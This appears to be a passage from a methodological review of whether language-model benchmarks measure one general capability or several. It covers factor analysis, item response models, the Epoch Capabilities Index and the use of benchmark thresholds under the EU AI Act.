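Leakage means that information about the answers gets into the predictions. It happens easily when an evaluator fits the factors on all the data before dividing the models into folds.

The worst case is leaving the target benchmark in the factor analysis. Suppose four benchmarks are uncorrelated. Their average still correlates at 0.50 with each one, because each is a quarter of the average. An evaluator who used that average to "predict" one of the four would seem to explain 25% of its variance, while the average of the other three would explain none.

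A subtler leak occurs when the 20 models set aside help determine the means, loadings or weights, because they then influence the formula used to predict their scores. The effect is usually small with many models and few factors, but it favours the more complicated method, which has more parameters to fit. Near-copies cause a similar problem when one version of a model is in the training folds and another is in the test fold. Keeping each model family in a single fold prevents this.

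### Observational scaling laws

The observational scaling laws that Kearns used as a comparison come from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. To fit an ordinary scaling law, researchers train models of several sizes in one family and extrapolate to larger ones. Ruan and colleagues avoided the cost of training by using models that already existed. They assumed that all families share a few capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they convert training computation (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) into those capabilities:

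- capability = a × log(training computation) + b, where a and b depend on the family
- predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + c)))

P₁, P₂ and P₃ are a model's values on the first three principal components of its standard benchmark scores. The weights w and the constant c are fitted separately for each target task. A sum of 0 in the inner brackets gives a predicted accuracy of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%.

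The main data covered 77 base models from 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, maths, coding and similar skills. Three components explained about 97% of the variance, and the first explained nearly 80%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

Ruan and colleagues held out stronger models instead of benchmarks. They fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, which earlier researchers had called *emergent* because models seemed to acquire them suddenly at a certain scale. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues removed the GSM8K maths benchmark from the predictors, since it may test the same arithmetic. The components predicted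 the stronger models' scores much more accurately than training computation did.

They also predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning, and how well GPT-4 would do on two benchmarks of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The agent results are weaker evidence because the test sets contained only the top 10% of models, a handful at most. As a better safeguard, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, and the predictions for the emergent tasks held up.

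This is good evidence that a few benchmark components can predict performance on other tasks. It is less informative about whether one capability would be enough, because the main comparisons were with training compute and model size rather than a plain average of the benchmarks.

### Five predictions about a leaderboard

Zhu (2026) made that comparison in *One Capability or Many?*. The data come from a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests all the models itself. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to be included, and the main tests use the 96 that had scores on all twelve.

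Zhu classes four of the twelve benchmarks as economic because they imitate paid or practical work. They are GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (using software tools while talking to a simulated user). The other eight cover science, knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu set the thresholds in advance. File timestamps put the plan 59 minutes before the data capture, although Zhu deposited it publicly only later.

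| Prediction | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the shared variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Yes |
| Adjusting for date reduces its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It kept only one factor | No |
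| Several factors predict economic scores better than the average | Interval above zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Yes, with linear methods |

Release date stands in for model size because developers seldom publish the sizes of their leading models. Zhu fitted a straight line predicting each benchmark's scores from release date, then repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall. As with model size, the adjustment removes real progress along with anything else that changes over time.

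The original plan was to use one row per base model. Analyzed that way, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have passed the 15-point threshold. Zhu kept the analysis by configuration as the main one and reported a failure. The threshold itself has a weak basis, since Zhu acknowledges deriving it from a misreading of Kearns's results.

The 74.5% is also sensitive to how the analysis is done. Keeping one configuration per model reduced the sample only from 96 to 89 but raised the share to 90.2%. Using ranks instead of scores raised it to 94.5%. All these shares come from a three-factor solution, which none of the usual rules for choosing the number of factors selected. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which by definition accounts for all the shared variance.

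In the date-adjusted three-factor solution, all four economic benchmarks loaded at least 0.50 on the same factor. But AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, loaded 0.69 on it, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" describes that factor only loosely.

### How much the extra factors helped

Zhu then predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, refitting the factors within every fold. The table shows the best result for each set of predictors, averaged over the four targets.

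| Predictors | Typical error (standard deviations) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors, date, size and similar details | 0.438 | 80% |

The average is a strong predictor, and the three factors reduce its squared error by about a sixth. The gain was positive for all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The gain was almost the same, at 0.038, with one configuration per model.

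These figures are for *ridge regression*, a linear method that limits the size of the weights. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average on all four targets, by 0.23 and 0.18 in squared error. Zhu points out that the trees were less accurate to begin with, and that three inputs are a lot for them to fit with only 96 configurations. The plan didn't specify a prediction method, so the result depends on a choice made later.

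The way Zhu calculated factor scores probably contributed to the reversal. When factors are correlated, the formula used in the prediction test removes from each score most of what that factor shares with the others. This would explain why the "dominant" first factor predicts so badly alone. A linear regression can recover a model's overall strength by adding the three scores, but a decision tree does this poorly because it splits the data on one score at a time. Repeating the test with ordinary factor scores would show whether the reversal remains.

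The gain also doesn't prove that there is more than one capability. A plain average gives every benchmark the same weight, so better weights could improve predictions even with a single capability. For example, if a single capability had loadings of 0.95 on six of the eleven predictors, 0.80 on the other five and 0.90 on the target, the average would explain 79.0% of the target's variance and the best possible weights would explain 79.8%. That gain of 0.8 percentage points is about a fifth of the one Zhu found.

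Bunched scores may explain some of the rest. Most models score near zero on CritPt, a set of hard physics problems, so its relation to easier benchmarks is curved. Extra factors can help a linear formula fit that curve. Zhu could check this by repeating the prediction test on transformed scores.

Even if the extra factors reflect real capabilities, those capabilities need not be economic. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, with an average gain of 0.048 across all eight. Zhu also never withheld all the economic benchmarks at once. When Terminal-Bench v2.1 was the target, the predictors still included the three other economic benchmarks and Terminal-Bench Hard, a closely related benchmark that the original plan had counted as economic. A harder test would withhold all five and predict the economic scores from the other seven benchmarks.

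### Why the two tests can disagree

The structural test checks whether a group of benchmarks shares enough variance to count as a factor, while the predictive test checks whether extra factors reduce errors in predicting scores on left-out benchmarks. A small second factor can fail the structural test but pass the predictive one.

Suppose all twelve benchmarks have a loading of 0.85 on a general factor, and the four economic ones also have a loading of 0.35 on a separate economic factor. The second eigenvalue would be only about 0.52. In Zhu's sample of 96, parallel analysis would keep a second factor only if that eigenvalue exceeded 1.57, so it would miss the economic factor. Yet predicting an economic benchmark from both factors instead of the average would raise the explained variance from 76% to 81%.

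Parallel analysis is especially strict when one factor dominates. The eigenvalues of twelve standardized benchmarks must add up to 12, and the first in Zhu's unadjusted data was 9.53. That left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed almost two-thirds of that to reach the required 1.57, but it was 0.91. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that the economic benchmarks measure nothing distinct.

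Zhu recommends that anyone introducing a benchmark run both tests:

1. Adjust every benchmark for release date, fit a factor model with correlated factors to the residuals, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. Leave the new benchmark out, predict it from several factors refitted within each fold, and check whether they beat a single average. Use a regularized linear method such as ridge regression, and report tree-based methods too.

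In Zhu's interpretation, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a construct. One that passes only the second shares something with the other benchmarks beyond the general average, but doesn't form a factor of its own. One that passes neither is measuring the general trend of progress again.

The last interpretation can be wrong, because a benchmark of a completely new skill could also fail both tests. It could fail the second because its scores would be hard to predict from any combination of existing benchmarks, and it might fail the first because a factor needs more than one benchmark to define it. Zhu accepts that a benchmark for a construct missing from the suite needs an outside criterion, such as success at real work. The evaluator can then test whether adding the benchmark improves predictions of that criterion, which is closer to the usual meaning of incremental validity.

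### Predicting from a few questions

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, worked with individual answers instead of benchmark totals. Their dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used a multidimensional version of item response theory:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)))

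g is a model's general ability, θ₁ and θ₂ are two narrower abilities, and k₁ and k₂ measure how much the question depends on θ₁ and θ₂, respectively. As before, a is the question's discrimination and b is its difficulty.

The researchers fitted the questions' parameters to 55 models and tested the method on the other 10, over 20 random splits. For each test model, the method chose questions one at a time from a set of 16 tasks, picking those whose answers would be most useful. Its average error in predicting the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. Some error is unavoidable because the researchers measured accuracy on each task with 128 questions, so chance alone could produce an average error of up to about 3.5 points.

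This is also a test of whether one ability is enough. With 16 questions, a one-dimensional version predicted about as well as the multidimensional one, but with 128 questions the multidimensional version had a lower error on every task. Narrower abilities may therefore improve predictions only once there are enough answers to estimate them. The main study left out reasoning models, though a small trial included one. It also used mostly short tasks with clear right answers, so it is a limited guide to how today's agents would do.

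The 112 tasks were also new only to the test models. The 55 training models had already answered the tasks' questions, and the method used those answers to estimate each question's difficulty. It can therefore predict with little compute how a new model will do on an existing benchmark, but it can't predict any model's score on a benchmark that no model has taken.

### Rating what each question demands

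*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by rating the questions themselves. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and attention to detail. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". GPT-4o used written criteria to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

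A language model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To estimate ability in natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science. Unlike a factor score, the estimate does not depend on how other models perform.

The preprint of the study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), gives a simple example. If a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

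To make the predictions, they trained a *random forest*, which combines many decision trees, on each model's past results. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored it by the AUC, as Desai and colleagues did, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text did about as well on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and much further on unfamiliar benchmarks.

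"Held out" means something different in each of these studies, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Study | What the test held out | What a prediction for a benchmark requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Stronger models | Weaker models' scores on it |
| Zhu | One benchmark as a predictor, and a fifth of the configurations | The other configurations' scores on it |
| Krumdick and colleagues | Ten models, and their answers on 112 tasks | Other models' answers to its questions |
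| Zhou and colleagues | Whole tasks or benchmarks | Ratings of its questions |

### Prediction and explanation

A variable can predict benchmark scores well without explaining them. In Zhu's data, a model's release date and size accounted for 46% of the variance in economic scores, but we can't learn from them what skills those benchmarks require. The three factors predict better but are hardly more informative, since their names are an analyst's guess about what the benchmarks with high loadings have in common.

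ADeLe aims to do both. One reasoning model in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, although all three are supposed to test reasoning. ADeLe's ratings suggest different reasons for the two lower scores. OlymMATH demands much more reasoning than GSM8K, while GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

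The same ratings can be used to check a benchmark's content without using correlations between models. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark *sensitive* to an ability if its questions' demand for that ability has an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1 on that scale. They call it *specific* if every unrelated demand averages below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks they examined did well on both. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation but was sensitive only to attention and scanning. The sensitivity rule is debatable, because a benchmark containing only level-4 reasoning questions would count as insensitive to reasoning, even though it could separate models with ability near that level.

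The ADeLe Team argue that defining capabilities in advance is better than discovering them by factor analysis. They are right that factor analysis misses any capability that every current model has, or that none has, because such a capability produces no differences between models. But ADeLe's scales are distinct in a different sense from the one discriminant validity requires. In ADeLe, two demands count as separate if many tasks could require a lot of one and little of the other, even if the models that are good at one are always good at the other.

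The predictions also support the explanations less than they seem to. The random forest learns from the demand ratings and never uses the ability levels, so its accuracy shows that the ratings are informative but doesn't show that a low ability caused a particular failure. An estimate of one ability can also partly reflect another, since a level-4 science question may require level-4 logic too. A more direct test would be to rewrite questions to raise one demand while keeping the others fixed. If the explanation is right, models with a low ability on that scale should succeed less often, by roughly the amount their curves predict, while models whose ability is well above the new level should hardly change.

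## Combining the scores into one capability number

Most people who look at benchmark results want one number for each model, but that number measures general capability only if the evidence supports a single underlying capability. Benchmarks in different subjects should correlate well, including among models of similar size and age, and adding further factors shouldn't change the conclusions much. If these conditions hold, the number estimates a model's level on whatever the benchmarks measure in common. It doesn't cover abilities that none of them test, and two models with the same number can have different strengths.

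If the benchmarks don't correlate, an average can still be a useful index, like the invented score for office assistants.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, publishes an index that assumes a single capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models that had taken different tests. They had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

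Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the curve from item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or about 72%.

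WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with capability near 145 more sharply, while WeirdML separates models over a wider range.

### How overlapping models link the benchmarks

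Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, and each scored 50%. To compare them, we need a third model that was tested on both. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.10 and the third model scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, its capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard benchmark's. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder, and the new model is 30 points more capable than the old one.

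In practice the slopes are unknown too, so Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which requires many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustment for guessing and similar limits.

The link depends on the single-capability assumption. If the third model had been unusually good at the easy benchmark's subject and scored 95%, the estimated gap between the old and new models would have been 39 points instead of 30. Adding more linking models helps only if they don't all share that strength.

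### How two models fix the scale

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit.

Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores are fixed by definition, so they have no uncertainty, and any other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. A gap of 10 points is half the gap between the two anchor models, but GPT-5's score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

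### How well one number fits

In the original version, the curves explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues calculated these figures on the same scores they used to fit the curves, not on held-out scores.

They also compared the index with METR's time horizon, which is based on how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. They fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variance. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%.

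This is useful convergent evidence, since METR uses its own tasks and a different kind of measurement. But mixing old and new models probably inflates the agreement.

### How a weighted average differs

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a simpler approach. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, and each category has 25% of the weight. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. Their average is 26.05, which matches the published total of 26.0 apart from rounding.

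The equal weights are a decision about what matters, so the average would still have a clear meaning if coding and science scores didn't correlate, whereas Epoch's number would not. But the average requires results in every category, while Epoch's method can score a model with results on only some of the tests.

The two methods also weight improvements differently. An average counts a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark the same as a rise from 85% to 95%. On Epoch's curve for ARC-AGI, the first rise corresponds to 1.9 points of capability and the second to 5.8.

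Both methods depend on choices about content. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on their estimates. Fixed category weights keep coding at 25% of the total when another coding test is added, but people still have to choose those weights.

### Do Epoch's correlations support one number?

Epoch AI offers a correlation analysis as grounds for the index. It covers 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and sorts them into maths, coding, reasoning and "other". The median Spearman correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's notes on the method give these two figures the other way round and count 15 benchmarks, apparently by mistake.)

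Benchmarks in the same category converge well. The gap between the two medians is 0.11, below the 0.15 that the maths claim required, so the evidence that the categories measure different things is fairly weak. The median across categories is 0.68, which supports the single-capability claim because it is above the illustrative minimum of 0.60.

However, supporting the single-capability claim also requires ruling out size, release date and format as explanations, which these medians don't do. Epoch warns that wide ranges of release dates raise some of the correlations. Its time-horizon data cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024.

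Some of the correlations are also very imprecise. A correlation of 0.73, the overall median, would have a 95% interval from about −0.43 to 0.98 if it were computed from five independent models. The "other" category isn't a construct, so including it in the same-category median may make the categories look less distinct than they are.

Epoch also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks. This adds little support, because the index already includes those benchmarks' scores.

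A better test would repeat the analysis on models released within a year of one another, leave out the "other" category, and require at least 30 models for each pair. If the correlation between categories stayed above 0.40, the case for one number would be much stronger.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what the single number leaves out. It applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half of the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed for it. The second separates two groups of benchmarks:

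| Higher scores on the second component | Lower scores on the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company (0.42) | VideoMME (−0.35) |
| OSUniverse (0.37) | VPCT (−0.28) |
| OSWorld (0.35) | FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26) |
| Factorio Learning Environment (0.33) | |

The benchmarks on the left test multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer. Those on the right test video and image understanding and very hard maths. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the name.

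The evidence for this component is weak. It was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps using the five most similar models. For a Claude model, those were probably other Claude models, so filling the gaps could have strengthened the pattern. The top five models are also closely related, so they can't be treated as independent cases.

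Ho and colleagues found something similar in the errors of their one-number model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. This similarity makes the second component more believable, but both analyses use essentially the same data.

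If the pattern is real, it may reflect what a developer chose to train its models on rather than how language models' abilities are naturally organized. The general component could come from a single underlying ability, which Epoch's article calls the "deep" explanation, or from developers' separate work on many abilities, which it calls the "contingent" one. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because heavy investment in coding agents apparently didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced maths.

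Someone choosing a model for one kind of work can look at Epoch AI's separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch explains that a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. A specialized model may have a low general index and still be the best choice in its own field.

### Four axes instead of one

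In 2026, another group of researchers extended the index to four abilities, which they interpreted as abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. They also added human results. Most people find puzzles like those in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

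The four-ability version predicted left-out scores better than the single index did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs also produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones.

The fourth ability may also reflect the age of the tests, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly had no results from models released after mid-2024. The extension shows why one scale is a poor way to compare models with people, but it is weaker evidence that models differ from one another in exactly four ways.

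### A similar ranking from other data

If the index measures something general, a different collection of tests should rank models in much the same order. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) assembled results on 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks of AI agents. It fitted a simpler item response model, in which every task has the same slope, and compared its ranking of models with Epoch's.

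| Ranking | Models in both | Spearman correlation with Epoch's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| General | 74 | 0.84 |
| Programming | 56 | 0.85 |
| Maths | 63 | 0.84 |

This is good evidence that the general ranking doesn't depend on Epoch's exact choice of tests or on using whole-benchmark scores. But the two sources aren't independent, because they share at least six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench. Differences in release date probably raise the correlation here too.

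The programming and maths rows show convergence but not discrimination. They would show that the programming and maths rankings measure different things only if Messier's maths ranking agreed clearly better with Epoch's maths ranking than with Epoch's programming ranking.

### The scale has no natural unit

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the data can't show this.

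The curve that converts benchmark scores into capability determines which score gains count as equal gains in capability. A logistic curve makes the step from 85% to 95% about three times as large as the step from 50% to 60%, while a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% makes them equal. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, the two fitted the data about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variance.

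The same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the measure. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which by their conversion formula is about a 7.6-fold increase in time horizon each year. We can't tell from the benchmark results whether capability itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

The problem matters most for claims about acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis suggests that the tests may have changed instead. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards emphasize maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. These benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. Lewis accepts that the same data would also fit a real acceleration. Another reason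 for caution is that Ho and colleagues' detection method gave false alarms 38% of the time on average in simulations without any acceleration.

Lewis was writing about an earlier version of the index. Epoch has since changed its statistical method, but the objection still applies because the current version uses the same logistic curve.

### What rankings can support

The objection affects the order of the models much less than the distances between them. On a single benchmark, the order stays the same under any curve that gives more capable models higher scores. Across many benchmarks, the order can change a little because the curve affects how much each benchmark counts. Lewis reports that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so replacing the values with ranks loses little overall.

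Rankings also tend to be less sensitive to scoring rules than scores are. In TheAgentCompany, one of the benchmarks that Krsteski and colleagues analysed, agents succeeded on 15% of attempts when they had to pass every check, but passed 34% of the checks on average. The 18 agents ranked almost identically under the two rules, with a correlation of 0.986. Likewise, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers for its index, scores rose slightly but the rankings stayed largely the same.

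A ranking is enough to show which model leads, when another overtook it and how long each lead lasted. For example, Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These leads are measured in calendar time, so comparing them doesn't require a unit of capability. The result still depends on which models Epoch tested and on whether the gap between first and second place was larger than the uncertainty.

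Predicting benchmark scores doesn't require a capability scale with a natural unit. If someone stretched part of the scale, they could adjust each benchmark's curve relating capability to expected score, and each model's expected scores would stay the same. But a ranking can't show that one improvement was twice as large as another, or that progress is speeding up.

### Why the check needs repeating

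Benchmark scores that correlate in one generation of models may not correlate in the next. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* groups models by release date and measures how much of the variance in scores on four benchmarks the first principal component explains.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
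| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period includes early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. The paper suggests that these models improved more at searching for solutions than at recalling knowledge, so benchmark scores that had risen together began to diverge.

The 64% is almost no evidence for this. With only four models, the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would explain a little over 60% of the variance on average by chance. The paper notes that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models.

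A version with five benchmarks gives somewhat better evidence. The share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, which corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71. But each period had only seven models, and with a sample that small, a single correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.95. The fall could easily be due to chance, and saturation is another possible cause.

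The paper also describes a "great rotation" in the general component after DeepSeek V3 joined the sample. The rotation was only 6.4 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the old and new weights), so the general scores would hardly change.

The study does show why an evaluator should test recent models separately. Across all 22 models, the first component of the four-benchmark set still explained 93% of the variance, so pooling them could hide specialization among the newest ones.

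### What a larger test would need

A study would need about 50 independent models in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one correlation from 0.90 to 0.71. Averaging over many pairs of benchmarks would somewhat reduce the number needed. Few six-month periods produce 50 independent models, so researchers may have to use longer periods and adjust for release date within each.

The benchmarks should include several in each subject and cover a wide range of difficulty. Both groups of models should have a similar spread of ability and be tested on the same benchmarks with the same set-up. That means running older models on newer tests, which is easiest for models whose weights are public. Researchers should also resample whole model families to get an interval for the change. A significant second factor in only one period is not enough to show a change, because the difference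 between periods could be due to chance.

### Signs that an index no longer measures one thing

A publisher can look for warning signs each time it adds models or benchmarks, although each sign has other possible causes.

| Sign | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks correlate less among recent models | Saturation, or models too similar in ability |
| One developer's models repeatedly beat their predicted scores in one subject | Training on the test questions, or a different set-up |
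| Models that took the same two benchmarks imply very different gaps in difficulty | Noisy scores, or an unsuitable curve |
| Removing one subject reorders the leading models | Gaps that were already smaller than the uncertainty |
| The same second factor appears in new models and new benchmarks | A shared answer format or scoring rule |

If none of the other explanations accounts for a sign, the publisher should report separate scores for each subject. It can still publish a total with stated weights, as long as it stops describing the total as a measure of one capability.

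## Using capability scores in regulation

The EU's AI Act ties legal duties to how capable a model is. It has extra rules for general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If officials use benchmark scores to decide which models these rules cover, invalid scores could lead them to apply the rules to the wrong models.

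### The AI Act's capability test

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, text as of 27 July 2026), a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable tools that include benchmarks. A model also counts if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Future of Life Institute's annotated Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

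The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training computation exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This is the only numerical threshold in Article 51. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks, but the July 2024 text sets no benchmark score that would bring a model under the rules.

The definition compares models with the current leaders, so a ranking is nearly enough to apply it, and the capability scale doesn't need a natural unit. But any fixed cutoff score will go out of date as the leaders improve.

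When the Commission makes its own decision, it considers the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training computation
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's adaptability, autonomy and access to tools
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes is high at 10,000 registered business users
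- the number of registered end users

These criteria don't need to correlate. A model's popularity matters because it affects how far harm could spread, even if popularity is unrelated to capability. The list is therefore more like the office-assistant index than a measure of one construct.

*Recital 111* of the AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". Correlations among benchmarks can support the claim that a score predicts generality and capabilities, but they can't show that it predicts risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that classification under Article 51 may become meaningless if nobody checks whether the benchmarks capture the risk.

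The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

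### A proposed benchmark threshold

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe a possible benchmark threshold in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

The measure of general capability is the first principal component of 33 models' scores on four benchmarks. A model's value on this measure is the weighted sum of its benchmark scores, each expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

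GPQA-diamond is a selection of hard GPQA questions, and level 5 is the hardest part of MATH. Hobbhahn and colleagues set an illustrative threshold at GPT-4o's score of 0.99, which eight models exceeded.

A single general threshold assumes that the benchmarks measure a single capability, so their scores should converge across subjects and formats. The first component explained 69% of the variance, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.59 between the four benchmarks. That is just below the illustrative minimum of 0.60, but faulty scores may have distorted it. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, ranked 31st of 33 because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the hard maths questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which is almost certainly another error.

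Hobbhahn and colleagues call their example a proof of concept and acknowledge that it contains failures. In real use, the DeepSeek-R1 error would have exempted a leading model from the rules.

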